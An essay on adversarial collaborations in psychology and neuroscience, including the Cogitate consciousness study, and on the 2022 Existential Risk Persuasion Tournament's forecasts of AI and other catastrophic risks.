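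By the standard set out in the previous section, this result was not decisive. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override representativeness. But they got opposite answers to the crux they had agreed on, depending on an auxiliary assumption. Mellers and colleagues say openly that they disagreed at the start and still disagreed at the end. They would rather judge such a project by whether it yields surprising results and new testable hypotheses.

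A later replication gave Kahneman's side more support, at least on Linda. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a pre-registered replication with 1,032 participants that compared "and" with "and are". It found the conjunction fallacy for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, but did not find the fallacy for James. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry on the original paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

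### The protocol

Kahneman had drafted rules for this kind of project, and the team revised them after its own mishaps. The published version has eight steps:

1. Before writing a critique or attempting a refutation, a researcher considers proposing joint research. If the theories or the laboratories' habits are far apart, the two sides ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, who coordinates the work, referees disagreements and collects the data.
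2. The two sides agree on the details of an initial study. Each looks for results that would change their mind at least somewhat, and says beforehand how they would interpret results that go against their theory. The arbiter records all this.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the initial study includes a replication that both accept.
4. Everyone accepts in advance that the initial study will be inconclusive. Each side may propose one more experiment once the results are in, and the arbiter settles any disputes over its design.
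5. They agree to publish a single article with everyone as an author. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the shared conclusions. If the two sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, and the arbiter holds them to a length fixed in advance.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating, provided the article explains what happened.
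7. Everyone works quickly and to agreed deadlines, since delay tends to breed discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and editors receive a warning that major revisions may be impossible.

Step 4, the most unusual, lets each side use Kahneman's "15 IQ point benefit" once, if it turns its new explanation into an experiment that the opponent helps to plan. Experiments 2 and 3 came about this way. Limiting each side to one extra study also means that the project ends, though the argument may remain unresolved, as it did here.

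Step 6 gives a losing side a reason to stay, because a side that leaves cannot suppress the data and loses its influence over how the article describes them.

Under the protocol, participants say which results would change their minds, but they do not have to say by how much or give a probability for each outcome. An arbiter can hold someone to "I expect no effect with this phrase" much more easily than to "this would change my mind to some extent", which almost any small concession will satisfy.

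Three arbiters described further duties to Isch and colleagues. They paused heated meetings, moved adversaries into separate email threads and pressed busy people to meet deadlines. One of them analyzed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she could not favor anyone.

### An earlier dispute that ended better

The 2001 paper introduced adversarial collaboration as a new method. Edwin Locke wrote to point out that he had taken part in a very similar project with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, published in 1988. In November, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published an *Erratum* (2001) with an apology. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, recounts the 1988 project.

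Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder toward a goal if they help to set it. Latham's experiments suggested that it made little difference, and Erez's that it mattered a good deal. Each reviewed the other's studies, and then, with Locke as mediator, they listed every difference in procedure that might explain the conflict. Erez used group discussions and Latham did not. Erez worked in Israel, which is a more collectivist society, and Latham in North America. They also found that Latham's experimenters were friendly, thanked people for coming and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's simply stated the score to reach and the time allowed. Their published articles had not made this last difference clear.

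They ran four experiments, each designing two. Both then agreed that a goal set by someone else works as well as one people help to set, as long as the experimenter presents it supportively. Most of the other differences on their list had little effect, or affected commitment to the goal but not performance. The article reported mistakes the experimenters had made and closed with a comment from each author. Some disagreement remained, but far less than between Kahneman and Hertwig.

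SIOP attributes the resolution to the people involved, who could admit they might be wrong, did not dislike each other, were curious about the contradiction and had a mediator they both trusted. The nature of the dispute probably helped too, because Latham and Erez had each found a real effect of their own procedure and neither had to disown earlier data. Kahneman and Hertwig, by contrast, disagreed about what goes on in people's minds, and each could accept every number in the table above without giving up his explanation.

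### How often adversaries change their minds

Mellers and colleagues hoped that adversarial collaboration would become the norm. Isch and colleagues searched for such projects in spring 2022 and found 18, on subjects including loss aversion, parapsychology and consciousness. They probably missed some, especially projects that did not use the name. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) still concludes that the method needs wider adoption to be effective.

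Isch and colleagues contacted all 87 people found in the search, and 29 replied, from 13 projects. About 34 percent of the respondents reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported that they had not, and the remaining 41 percent said it was complicated. One person in this last group objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

Even the 34 percent is probably too high, because the survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, and a person could answer yes on the opponent's behalf. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved toward them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Nobody said that the results had favored the other side, and Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side admitted complete defeat.

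One innocent explanation for this comes from an arbiter of several projects, who thought the results had not justified a complete change of mind because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand and were each partly right. But if 29 people all think the evidence favored their own side at least as much as the other, some of them are likely wrong.

The survey also has a serious selection problem. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered, although Isch and colleagues did find a project whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately. The 34 percent amounts to about 10 people. If none of the 58 people who did not respond had seen any change, the true share would be 11 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 78 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how uncertain the figure is. The survey leaves out projects that collapsed without producing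 a paper and researchers who turned down an invitation to collaborate. Isch and colleagues suspect that people who fear their theory will fail are the most likely to refuse.

The respondents agreed more about the experience itself. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long. They most often reported no personal conflict. Most rated the result above their other work, and none rated it below. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, though nine of those would need the right opponent or question. Several became more skeptical of their own field after seeing how easily a study's design can favor one answer.

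### Agreeing on the numbers but not on their meaning

A large recent project went wrong at a different stage from the Linda experiments. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of three rival views about political belief: that conservatives are more rigid thinkers, that left and right are about equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are the most rigid. A moderator who had not taken a side ran the analyses.

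The adversaries first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 ways that researchers had measured it and struck out any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then used a pretest with 2,012 people to pick matched pairs of political claims, such as one that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and one that state economies do better under Republican governors. They also chose sources that liberals and conservatives trusted to a similar degree.

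Two pre-registered studies followed, with a total of 6,181 participants. People rated the accuracy of a claim from 0 to 100, saw evidence for it and rated it again. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. Across both studies, people whose self-rated conservatism was one standard deviation higher moved about 0.6 to 1 point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme moved about 1 to 1.5 points less. Conservatism measured by attitudes to particular issues, such as abortion, was not reliably linked to rigidity.

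The whole team accepted these numbers and agreed that the effects were very small, but they did not agree on which theory had won. A believer in conservative rigidity could cite the fact that the difference between left and right pointed the same way in both studies, while a believer in symmetry could cite the fact that it was close to zero. Bowes and colleagues had deliberately not set a smallest effect that would matter, because they thought that any cutoff would be arbitrary and that earlier research offered no suitable benchmark. If they had agreed to treat anything under 2 points as no difference, symmetry would have won. A cutoff of half a point would have favored conservative rigidity, at least when politics was measured by people's own descriptions. A registered cutoff, like the one in the campus speech study, would have prevented this disagreement.

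After this project, anyone who had claimed a strong link between ideology and this kind of rigidity has to explain why the test their own side chose did not find one. But to agree on a measure, the team rejected 43 others, which much of the earlier evidence for conservative rigidity had used. The result therefore gives someone who still trusts those measures little reason to change their view.

### Help from language models

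Much of the work in adversarial collaborations is figuring out what the two sides disagree about and what would test it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues gave part of this work to AI in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), which addresses a dispute over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The two sides disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the faces belong to a group that is a minority in the viewer's own community.

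Large language models extracted and organized the competing claims and drafted candidate experiments. The researchers identified the central disagreements with the models' help, refined the drafts and pre-registered two studies that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the makeup of participants' communities. Participants overestimated minorities in general, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

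That is a better ending than most, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed to it. The team presents its project as an illustration and did not compare it with one run without AI. The team also suggests that a model can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. In a dispute about whether AI systems can be trusted, one side might well object to using a model as the observer.

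Agreement between two camps also leaves out anyone who did not take part. Other critics explain the overestimates without assuming that minorities attract special attention. They suggest that people pull their estimates toward a general expectation of how large a minority is. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a letter defending the salience account, replies that when 45 percent of the faces were Black, average estimates exceeded 50 percent. Pulling estimates toward an expectation below 50 percent could not produce that result.

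## Two theories of consciousness put to a joint test

Unlike the adversaries in the study of political rigidity, who agreed on one measure, consciousness researchers have no agreed measure of consciousness, and each camp has mostly gathered evidence for its own theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) observe that support for a theory often depends heavily on the methods researchers choose. Their paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reports the results of Cogitate, a project in which the proponents of two rival theories agreed on a test and left neutral researchers to carry it out. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and colleagues began planning the project in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025), and the paper came out in *Nature* seven years later.

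Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. A quantity called phi measures this ability. IIT's proponents think the part of the human brain with the most phi is probably a "hot zone" toward the back of the cortex.

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information widely. Proponents call the amplification "ignition" and give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

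The core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so Cogitate tested what each camp says about the brain. Ferrante and colleagues admit that a theorist can always keep the core by revising the claim about the brain.

### What each side predicted

The two camps agreed on three sets of predictions before data collection. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues later published them in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Their co-authors included Dehaene, Tononi and Christof Koch, another prominent supporter of IIT.

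| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mainly at the back; prefrontal activity adds nothing | The prefrontal cortex must hold it too |
| When is it active? | For as long as the person sees the picture | In a burst 0.3–0.5 seconds after the picture appears, and another after it disappears |
| Which areas work in synchrony? | Areas specialized for faces or objects with early visual areas, throughout | Areas specialized for faces or objects with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

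The team also registered what would count as a failure. On the first question, for example, a prediction would fail unless researchers could tell from activity in the relevant area both what kind of thing a person was looking at and which way it was facing. But this question was not critical for IIT, because IIT concerns what a network does to itself, not what an outside observer can read from it.

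IIT's proponents made their predictions about timing and synchrony for the back of the brain, and GNWT's made theirs for the front, so both could be right or both wrong. For example, a steady signal in visual areas is compatible with two short bursts in the prefrontal cortex. Cogitate was therefore closer to two separate tests than to a single test that one theory had to fail.

### The experiment

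The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and "false fonts" (meaningless shapes that resemble letters). Each category had 20 examples, shown from the front, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants had to spot two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object. Other faces and objects were then relevant to the task, while letters and false fonts were not. This let the team look for brain activity that accompanies seeing a picture even when the picture is irrelevant to the task.

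Three groups did the same task, each with a different method of recording brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 people, tracks blood flow and is good at showing where activity occurs. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, picks up the brain's magnetic fields and is better at showing when activity occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The electrodes show both location and timing precisely, but only in the places where doctors put them.

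Neutral teams collected and analyzed all the data. For fMRI and MEG, they refined the analysis on a third of the usable data, registered the refinements and then ran the analysis on the rest.

### Which predictions passed and which failed

A program trained to classify the electrode signals could tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy from the back of the brain and about 70 percent from the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50. Both camps had expected this to work. The program could also tell which way a face was turned with about 95 percent accuracy from the back of the brain, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. Prefrontal fMRI signals did not reveal the direction either. MEG gave 35 percent accuracy there, where guessing would give 33, and even that small excess may have leaked from other areas. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the brain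 did not improve accuracy. IIT's proponents had predicted this, but it also fits GNWT, in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding any.

IIT narrowly passed the timing test. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen. Among the 53 that responded selectively to faces, only 8 did. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still on the screen. IIT would have failed if the rules had required a lasting signal for every feature, but they required one for only a single feature, and information about category did last.

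GNWT's prediction about timing failed. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. A further search with looser timing found one electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted.

Both theories failed on the registered measure of synchrony, which checks whether the rhythms in two brain areas stay in step. The team then tried a different measure, which checks whether the strength of two signals rises and falls together. On this measure, the electrodes showed a link between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas at about the time GNWT's proponents had predicted. The links to early visual areas were brief or scarce, contrary to IIT. But this analysis was exploratory, so it justifies another test without changing GNWT's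 failure on the registered measure.

Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. They identified the lack of synchrony at the back of the brain as the most direct challenge to IIT, and the lack of a response when a picture disappeared as the most serious challenge to GNWT. The viewer's experience clearly changes when a blank screen replaces a picture, and according to GNWT, the workspace should register that change in some way.

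### How the proponents explained the failures

Both camps blamed auxiliary assumptions for their failed predictions. Each of these excuses has to be judged on the evidence for it.

The paper's discussion includes both camps' interpretations of the results. IIT's proponents wrote that the findings supported their main claim, that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They suggested that too few electrodes might explain the missing synchrony, since only 12 were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also thought they might have predicted the wrong frequency, and objected that the team had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes.

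The shortage of electrodes is a good excuse, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that it could explain the result. The excuses about frequency and the relaxed rule are weaker. The team did find synchrony at lower frequencies, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds while the pictures stayed up for 1 or 1.5, and it was mostly a by-product of the brain's initial response to the picture. Testing a different frequency would therefore not have confirmed the prediction that synchrony lasts. As for the relaxed rule, the team reports similar results when they included only active electrodes.

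On the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* argues that the study confirmed several of the theory's key predictions. Ignition followed the appearance of a picture, whether or not the picture mattered to the task and however long it was shown. The reply gives the predicted window as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, wider than the registered 0.3 to 0.5. It also objects that the study could not test the theory's most central claims, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible.

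That objection does limit what the study could confirm, because without pictures that people failed to notice, nobody can say whether the prefrontal response marks consciousness or just the arrival of an image. But the objection does little to excuse the failed prediction. If the workspace updates whenever the content of consciousness changes, it should update when a clearly visible picture disappears. Dehaene had also agreed to the design. Poor equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same analysis found responses to disappearance in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared.

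GNWT's failure is therefore harder to explain away than IIT's, because the experiment included a check on whether the method worked. The 12 electrodes used to test IIT's synchrony prediction could not provide such a check. Neither founder has given up his theory over these failures. In a February lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction. This is reasonable, since ignition did occur when pictures appeared, but the theory then needs another account of what happens when they disappear.

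### The charge of pseudoscience

The sharpest conflict began before the paper was published and was not between the two camps. Melloni presented the results at a conference in New York in June 2023. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the manuscript for *Nature* that July and doubted that the project meaningfully tested the theories. In September, Lau and others released an open letter, eventually signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience. The New York Times reports that they also thought Cogitate had not tested the theory's fundamental claims.

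The letter's case rests on IIT's implication that any system that integrates information is conscious to some degree, possibly including plants. The signatories saw no way to test this. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they say the pseudoscience label should apply until someone can test the theory as a whole, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components trivially shared by many others".

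This is a fair description of IIT's successes in Cogitate. Many theories place visual experience at the back of the brain, and some of them also imply that activity there lasts as long as the experience. A result that is just as probable on a rival theory cannot favor IIT over it. But the description does not fit IIT's failure, because the prediction that failed was synchrony, which Ferrante and colleagues consider more distinctive of IIT. In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, Liad Mudrik, who co-led Cogitate, defends the theory's testability on these grounds: "we managed to falsify one of its predictions." Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, adds that critics could make the same complaint about other theories. It would apply to GNWT, whose core Cogitate did not test directly either, although GNWT's proponents do not draw conclusions about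 plants.

The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The critics explained their objections at greater length, and Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view that consciousness is a matter of the computations a system performs. IIT's proponents start instead from experience and ask what kind of physical system could have it. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, assessed the charge critically and looked for lessons the whole field could use. The Conversation points out that both sides wanted to protect the field's reputation, the signatories from IIT and their opponents from loose accusations of pseudoscience.

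Cogitate's rules could not have prevented this dispute, because Dehaene and Tononi had agreed on what would count as a fair test but most of the field had not. A critic who thinks the test is irrelevant has no reason to accept the result.

### When a test matters to only one side

A second consortium, INTREPID, is testing IIT against two other theories. One is neurorepresentationalism, according to which conscious experience is the brain's best current representation of the body and the world. The other is based on active inference. In this theory, what a person consciously sees can change only if the person actively samples the world, such as by moving their eyes or shifting attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a plan the consortium published while still collecting data, shows how an experiment designed to test one theory can fail to test the others.

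Participants look at the center of a screen while a pattern rotates around it. After a while, a face off to one side seems to vanish, although it is still there. In the active condition, participants move their eyes to where the face was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still and the whole display moves, so that the image travels across the eye in the same way. Supporters of active inference predict with high confidence that the face will reappear sooner in the active condition. Supporters of neurorepresentationalism predict with medium confidence that there will be either no difference or a faster reappearance in the active condition, because moving the eyes might make people more alert. Supporters of IIT allow for both outcomes, with low confidence.

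If the face reappears sooner, all three camps can say they expected it. If there is no difference, only active inference has failed, so the experiment is a serious risk for active inference but almost none for IIT. Suppose, for illustration, that supporters of active inference give "sooner" a probability of 90 percent and "no difference" 10 percent, while IIT's supporters give each 50 percent. A faster reappearance then favors active inference over IIT by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, whereas no difference favors IIT by 5.

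INTREPID's remedy is to run several experiments, each built around a different theory, and to record how confident each camp is about each one:

| Experiment | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effect (high) | No change (high) | No change (medium) |
| 2 | Effect (medium) | Effect or no change (high) | No change (medium) |
| 3 (vanishing face) | Effect or no change (low) | Effect or no change (medium) | Effect (high) |

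Experiment 1 is the clearest test between the two theories, because supporters of IIT and of neurorepresentationalism are both highly confident of opposite results. The other two experiments are less balanced. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of whether space looks distorted near the eye's blind spot, where there are no light receptors. The consortium designed this test around IIT and acknowledges that the results will be most informative about that theory.

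The consortium plans to combine all the results in a Bayesian analysis that accounts for the stated confidences, and asks readers not to judge the theories until then. The wait gives every camp a reason to postpone conceding anything, but the stated confidences make failures harder to excuse, because theorists cannot later claim that a prediction they had marked "high" was peripheral. Theorists who hedge lose little when a prediction fails, but they also gain little when it succeeds. Cogitate ranked its predictions by importance but did not ask anyone for probabilities, and Ferrante and colleagues now say that the field urgently needs a formal way to combine evidence of different kinds.

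### What Cogitate gained without a loser

Cogitate's most tangible product is three large sets of recordings, all made with the same task. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes one of them. The workspace theory's defenders dispute the project's conclusions but praise its data sharing. Anyone who doubts an analysis can now run a different one on the same recordings, which is much better than arguing over two laboratories' incompatible experiments.

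Given these results, both camps also face pressure to make narrower claims. GNWT's proponents have to say whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, or only abstract information such as "this is a face". IIT's proponents have to say how the brain keeps track of which way a face is turned after the signal fades, and at what frequency they now expect synchrony. An experiment could answer these questions, which makes them better than asking which theory is right.

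But the project did not eliminate either theory, and Lau told The New York Times that he did not get the impression the challenges had "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who has a small part in INTREPID, had not expected the proponents to change their minds. In Nautilus, Seth recalls that Kahneman, who advised Cogitate, thought such projects could still be worthwhile because they might change other people's minds. That hope is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the method's defenders, since participants rarely concede. Testing it would require asking researchers outside both camps how likely they think each theory is, before and after the results.

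*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that Cogitate's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. This distinction matters in any field without agreed measures, including AI alignment. Opponents can fix every prediction in advance and still learn little if they have not first shown that their instrument would detect the effect, or if other theories predict the same result. Cogitate did best where it could show that its method worked, as with the missing response when a picture disappeared.

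A sharper test would have the two camps predict different results from the same intervention. IIT's proponents say that people would still experience faces if only the prefrontal cortex were switched off, while GNWT gives that area a necessary role. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments in monkeys and mice that include interfering with the prefrontal cortex. Its coauthors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. Animals also allow denser recordings than human patients do. But the animals cannot say what they saw, so the two camps will have to agree on which behavior shows that an animal was conscious of a picture, and on whether it could still produce that behavior with its prefrontal cortex disabled.

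## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first results

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast risks such as human extinction from AI by 2100 and debated their forecasts. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The organizers included Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, who now help run the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the organizers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately tend to hold particular views of the distant future.

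### How the tournament worked

Karger describes the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team saw what the others had concluded. Participants wrote down their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words in total.

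All participants estimated the chance that AI and other threats would cause extinction or a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

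The organizers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by stating what they really believe (the Brier score is one example). To reward persuasion, they had teammates vote on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners cash prizes.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-range substitutes are hard to find. A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money for predicting those answers accurately.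 The method assumes that the best way to guess a well-informed group's answer is to think hard about the question itself. It would not work with an arbitrary group, because someone guessing what a random New Yorker thinks about a complex topic might simply say 50 percent.

In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcome, and both did better than people with no incentive. Those questions resolved soon afterward, but nobody can yet check whether superforecasters' answers about 2100 are close to the truth. If the superforecasters share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting it.

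Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been discussing forecasts with for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every risk, but the superforecasters' familiarity with each other makes this weaker support for the optimists than it appears. The tournament's best-known figures are the participants' own probabilities, for which they received no accuracy reward.

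### A gap that four months of argument barely closed

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The rows for AI and nuclear war give the forecasts of experts in those fields, and there were only about ten nuclear experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
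| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The agreement on natural causes suggests that experts do not inflate every small probability. Forecasters can calculate the rate of asteroid impacts from a long record, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes.

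The two groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what it would do. The AI experts' median arrival date was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts saw a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 2 or 3 percent.

At the start, the AI experts had put extinction from AI at 6 percent and the superforecasters at 0.5 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' odds fell from about 13 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their forecasts. Karger puts little weight on the change because it might reflect the news at the time. Its statistical significance also depends on treating the forecasts as independent, although teammates had been talking for months.

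Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

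The overestimate counts against those believers, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. A person who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Continued disagreement is also not very surprising between Bayesians who start with different priors and have already seen most of each other's evidence.

### Complaints about the debate and the experts

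Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Participants mostly knew their teammates only by anonymous usernames.

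Karger read the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. In one type of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Karger now thinks the tournament should have asked fewer questions and given the arguments more structure.

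Poor discussion probably explains some of the failure to converge, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. In a 2023 follow-up project, a smaller group debated only AI, for much longer, and hardly converged either.

The choice of experts is a more serious problem for the 3 percent figure. The organizers recruited through professional networks and by contacting laboratories and think tanks, then picked from about 500 applicants. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another commenter on the announcement suggested that any expert willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is unusually open to strange ideas. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the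 experts were plainly wrong, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

The small change in participants' views is harder to interpret because about 51 percent of the experts left before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much, but that is hard to verify.

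People may also be unable to express such small probabilities at all. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. An institute employee expected a much weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed opinions. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect could match the eightfold gap between the groups.

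### How the forecasts for 2022 to 2025 turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers (the 172 appears to count different deadlines separately). The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in a report that September, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also disagreed publicly about how AI would do at the Olympiad.

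| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasting 50 percent on every question would have beaten both groups. The experts were still closer than the superforecasters on all four questions, with likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.7 in their favor. Rapid improvement in language models was behind all four surprises, so the ratios are not independent and should not simply be multiplied, which would give about 65. The combined evidence is probably closer to that of one or two questions.

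On climate technology, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but it happened only in AI. Two climate questions are weak evidence that specialists in general expect too much of their own technology, though a skeptic could read the results that way and conclude that the AI specialists got lucky.

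Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

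### Accuracy did not go with either view of the long run

People who use these forecasts often have to choose which group to believe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, treats the tournament as the best source on future biological catastrophes, and its results depend heavily on whether it uses the experts' figures or the superforecasters'. A natural way to choose would be to see who does best on the questions that have resolved and trust their forecasts for 2100.

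The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-range forecasts and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about AI than the others.

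The tournament therefore gives neither optimists nor pessimists about AI evidence that their side forecasts better. It also does not show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions, because the study would have had trouble detecting a link between skill and views on AI risk even if one existed.

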